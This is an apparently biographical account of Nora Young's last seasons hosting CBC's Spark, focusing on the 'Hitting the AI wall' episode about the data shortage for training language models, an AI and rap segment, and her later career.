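Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from enormous amounts of text. CBC released an episode on this subject, "Hitting the AI wall", on April 26, 2024. Young began by asking whether it was ethical to train AI on this material and what would happen if the material ran out. She told listeners that good writing by humans is finite and that companies were going to great lengths to get more. She cited a New York Times report that OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, had transcribed over a million hours of YouTube videos.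 She added that Meta had reportedly discussed buying the publisher Simon & Schuster.

Her first guest was Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and professor emeritus at New York University, who had warned in 2022 that deep learning, the technique behind these models, was hitting a wall. He thought companies had already used nearly all the good data they could get, and that progress had slowed since OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. He also thought more data would not solve the main problem, which was that the models predict what people would probably say and so go wrong when a case differs from their training data. He compared them to driverless cars, which had attracted about $100 billion in investment and still struggled with oddly placed traffic cones and hand-lettered signs.

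Young asked Marcus to explain synthetic data, which is computer-generated training material. He described developers of driverless cars taking data from the video game Grand Theft Auto, and said this helped only with situations that somebody had thought to simulate. When Young mentioned that people had compared synthetic data to inbreeding, he said the comparison better fitted models learning from one another's mistakes. In his example, which he warned he might have slightly wrong, an OpenAI system answered that no African country begins with K, overlooking Kenya, and Google's system picked up the error by training on that output.

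Young then asked whether the next models would learn from synthetic data even if nobody used it deliberately, since chatbots were filling the internet with text. Marcus agreed that the data supply was getting worse, and blamed companies for taking each other's data in breach of their terms of service.

Marcus wanted researchers to combine neural networks with symbolic AI, which represents facts and rules explicitly. One example he liked was Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry, which could solve some problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. He guessed that everything outside neural networks got about 2 per cent as much money as neural networks did. Young asked whether hitting a data wall might therefore be a good thing, at least temporarily. Marcus thought it might, because a slowdown could push companies toward something more reliable.

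That view dates from the spring of 2024, and AI did not stall. In July 2025, large language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. Marcus's point about driverless cars has held up a little better. Waymo, a sister company of Google, now carries paying passengers without a driver in several American cities, but only within limited areas.

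Most of Young's questions to Marcus took the slowdown for granted. At one point in her narration, she credits him with the view that GPT-4 was a huge leap, then says without attribution that the competing models since then are "not really any better". She was probably still paraphrasing him, since her next sentence returns to what he thinks, but a listener could easily have taken the claim as a fact she had checked.

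### A different view of the data shortage

Ari Morcos gave the best answer to Marcus near the end of the hour. He had worked at Meta and DeepMind before co-founding DatologyAI, which helps other companies choose their training data. *Beyond Neural Scaling Laws*, a 2022 paper he co-wrote, challenged the idea that more data always makes a better model. Morcos told Young that most large datasets repeat a few common things. Once a model has learned them, each further example costs money to process and adds almost nothing to what it has learned.

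Young was more sceptical with Morcos than she had been with Marcus. She said she understood why rare cases mattered, but asked, "don't we need to know what mostly happens as well?" Morcos answered that repetition is useful up to a point, and that the right amount depends on how varied a thing is. Elephants look much alike, so a model needs relatively few pictures to learn what one is, while dogs vary a great deal and require many more. If developers use the smaller number for both, the model won't fully learn what a dog is, and using the larger one wastes computing power on elephants. The data usually arrives without labels, so his company's software has to identify the concepts in it, estimate how complicated each one is, and decide what to remove.

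Morcos thought people exaggerated the shortage. He said models were still improving on data they had already seen, and developers could show them the hardest examples repeatedly, as a student does with flashcards. He also said most of the world's data was private and companies were only beginning to use it. He had a commercial reason to believe this, since his company sold a remedy for the shortage, but Young had made clear what the company did.

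Young also asked Morcos whether better data would reduce AI's energy use. He said his company could already cut the data needed for training by a factor of two to four, and that well-chosen data made it possible to build smaller models, which cost less to run. Young raised the subject herself in 2024, whereas in 2007 Spark had covered the energy use of gadgets only after a listener complained.

Young had no guest from OpenAI or any other company then building the largest models, and nobody defended those companies when Marcus accused them of stealing data and losing their moral compass. She did quote Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying that the era of relying on giant models was ending, but this remark, the closest thing to a reply, mostly supported Marcus.

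### AI and rap

Between these two interviews, Young played part of a conversation with Enongo Lumumba-Kasongo, who teaches music at Brown University and raps as Samus. They discussed whose work AI systems copy and who gets paid. The excerpt was left over from the previous week's *Spark*, which, according to CBC's listing, was about whether generative AI has ended the human monopoly on musical talent.

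Lumumba-Kasongo's main example was FN Meka, an animated rapper whose creators promoted him as AI but never made clear what the AI did. A Black rapper, Kyle the Hooligan, had recorded the voice and was not properly paid. The character drew more than a billion views on TikTok. Capitol Records signed him in 2022, then dropped him within months after an outcry. Lumumba-Kasongo connected the case to blackface minstrelsy, in which white performers from the 1820s onward caricatured Black people on stage. She argued that in both cases performers could borrow Black expression for as long as it suited them without living with the consequences of being Black.

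Young said the public discussion was mostly about stars such as Drake and The Weeknd, and asked who really stood to lose. Lumumba-Kasongo took the concern about stars seriously. Voice filters can imitate them well because there are so many recordings to learn from, and people have a reason to imitate them because audiences already care about their voices. But she worried more about beginners. If the big labels decide that tools are a better investment than people, smaller labels may follow, and young musicians may stop seeing music as a way to make a living.

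She was less impressed by AI as a writer. When she asked ChatGPT for a rhyme in the style of Samus, the result reflected her interest in video games but was childish, with no complexity in the metre.

Young's last question was whether generative AI conflicted with people's use of songs to document their lives and work through their feelings. In her book, she had asked much the same thing about status updates and notebooks. Lumumba-Kasongo thought AI did conflict with this use of songs, most sharply in rap, where audiences expect performers to write their own words and frown on ghostwriters. She also thought that a growing number of people who used the new tools would not mind.

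Young states her opinions most clearly in this part of the episode. She called FN Meka's origins "ethically dubious" and said the interview was about the ethical problems of using hip-hop artists' work in generative AI and the importance of lived human experience. She did not say what the law should require or whether companies should have to pay for training data.

### The AI questions Young chose

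Young's other AI episodes that season were mostly about AI in ordinary settings. "Can we put a watermark on reality?", from March 15, 2024, was about how people can tell what is real in an age of generative AI, and covered internet search, image watermarking and trust in journalism. A watermark can help people identify an image that carries one, but a missing watermark proves little, which may be why the producers did not treat watermarking as a complete answer.

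Despite the title of the April 5 episode, "Building more responsive, AI-driven infrastructure", CBC described it mainly in terms of climate change and the growing energy demands of digital technology. A week later, in "Should robots work for us or with us?", Young discussed robots that use new AI software to respond to people and their surroundings, and whether people were ready for them. Other episodes that year dealt with bias and privacy in health care, the human skills overlooked in discussions of automation, and AI security at the Paris Olympics and at borders.

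In a review dated January 9, 2023, on the Apple Podcasts page for CBC's *Spark*, a listener who called the show interesting but left-leaning objected to its treatment of racial bias in machine learning. The reviewer argued that a biased manager can hide his reasons, whereas anyone can feed data to a machine, look at the results and fix it. That argument is reasonable if outsiders have access to the machine, but Marcus later told Young that they often do not. Researchers had found in controlled tests that language models answered differently when addressed in African American English, but companies would not share the records that could show how people were using these systems for decisions about jobs or loans.

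From December 2023 to the end of the show, CBC listed no episode as being about AI escaping human control or causing a catastrophe. The episode with the closest title, "Control", from June 14, was about how people tend to believe they have control when they don't, and whether real agency would matter in a world full of AI. Some people in AI were already warning of these dangers, so leaving them out was a choice, though probably a natural one for a programme about everyday life.

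"Hitting the AI wall" spends a few seconds on the idea that AI could come to exceed humans or decide it no longer needs them. An unnamed speaker dismisses it in a recorded station-identification clip between interviews. The clip is not evidence of what Young believed, and she gave no view on that danger in the episode or on her website.

### The end of Spark

CBC marked Spark's 600th episode on January 12, 2024, with a programme on surprising reasons to be optimistic. By May, listeners knew that the show was ending. On *Spark*'s Apple Podcasts page, one reviewer wrote on May 10 that they were sad to hear it. Another wrote on May 25 that cancelling the show just as AI was taking hold seemed "an out of touch decision", because people who did not follow every trend needed the analysis. A third, on July 2, demanded to know what CBC was doing. These reviews came from fans who chose to post, so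 they cannot show how the wider audience felt.

The team spent several weeks saying goodbye. On May 24, Young revisited Spark's first stories about AI, social media and virtual work, which had seemed new in 2007 and by then dominated discussion of technology. Four days later, CBC released a 25-minute conversation between Young and her producer Michelle Parise about 17 years of making the show, with messages from special guests.

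The final new episode, "Three reasons to be hopeful about the future of tech", came out on June 21. According to the listings for CBC's *Spark*, Young did not want a retrospective and asked for something positive about the future. In the same note, the team wrote that they were sad to finish "at a time when you could argue it's needed most", which was close to what the listener had said in May. They gave no reason for the decision to end the show.

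CBC then repeated the ten parts of Being Human Now, a series within Spark on how digital technology was changing things like memory, friendship and death. The last part came out on August 30. Young had finished making new episodes in June, but she dates the end of the show to September 2024, after 17 seasons, probably because of the summer repeats.

### Reporting and retirement

Young stayed at CBC as senior technology reporter in its visual investigations unit, according to her University of Toronto biography. Visual investigations reporters examine photographs, video, satellite images and similar material to establish what happened. The job was considerably different from hosting Spark, where she could ask an expert whether an image was real. A reporter in such a unit may have to determine that before publication.

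After Spark ended, Young wrote on her website that she was researching AI and misinformation, including disinformation, which is spread deliberately. Those subjects suited her new post and continued the theme of proof from the watermarking episode.

Broadcast Dialogue, a trade publication for Canadian broadcasters, reported her retirement from CBC on August 12, 2026. The headline described her as the founding host of Spark and DNTO. She had first worked for the network 33 years earlier, as a freelancer on Brand X.

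### Public speaking, narration and board work

Young's talks reflected the changes in her work. In 2006, while she was making The Sniffer, she spoke about her experience in different media at Podcasters Across Borders, a Canadian podcasting conference. She spoke on that subject again in February 2009 at Northern Voice, a blogging and social media conference in Vancouver. The Vancouver Sun covered the event under the headline *Tweets and transformation*, with a subtitle about traditional media meeting social media. Young had firsthand experience of this, since by then she had spent a season and a half making a national radio show with material from its blog.

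Young discussed the virtual self, privacy, cyber activism and open data at CreativeMornings, a series of free morning lectures for people in creative work, which called her lecture eloquent. These topics match the argument of her book, which she took up again in her 2017 keynote in Hamilton.

In September 2020 the Nelson Star, a British Columbia newspaper, announced that Young would speak about the future of libraries. The topic suited her because public libraries help people find information without having to sell them anything, and she had argued that communities should benefit from data too.

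The speakers' bureau speakers.ca advertised her as an ideal guide for anyone who wanted to understand and plan for changes in technology. This pitch to companies leaves out the more political side of her talks. According to the profile, her favourite technology is her bicycle.

Young also narrated some episodes of Nature, the wildlife series on the American public broadcaster PBS. She volunteered on the board of Farm Radio International, which supports rural broadcasters making interactive radio in several African countries. Like Spark, these broadcasters make programmes with their audience's help.
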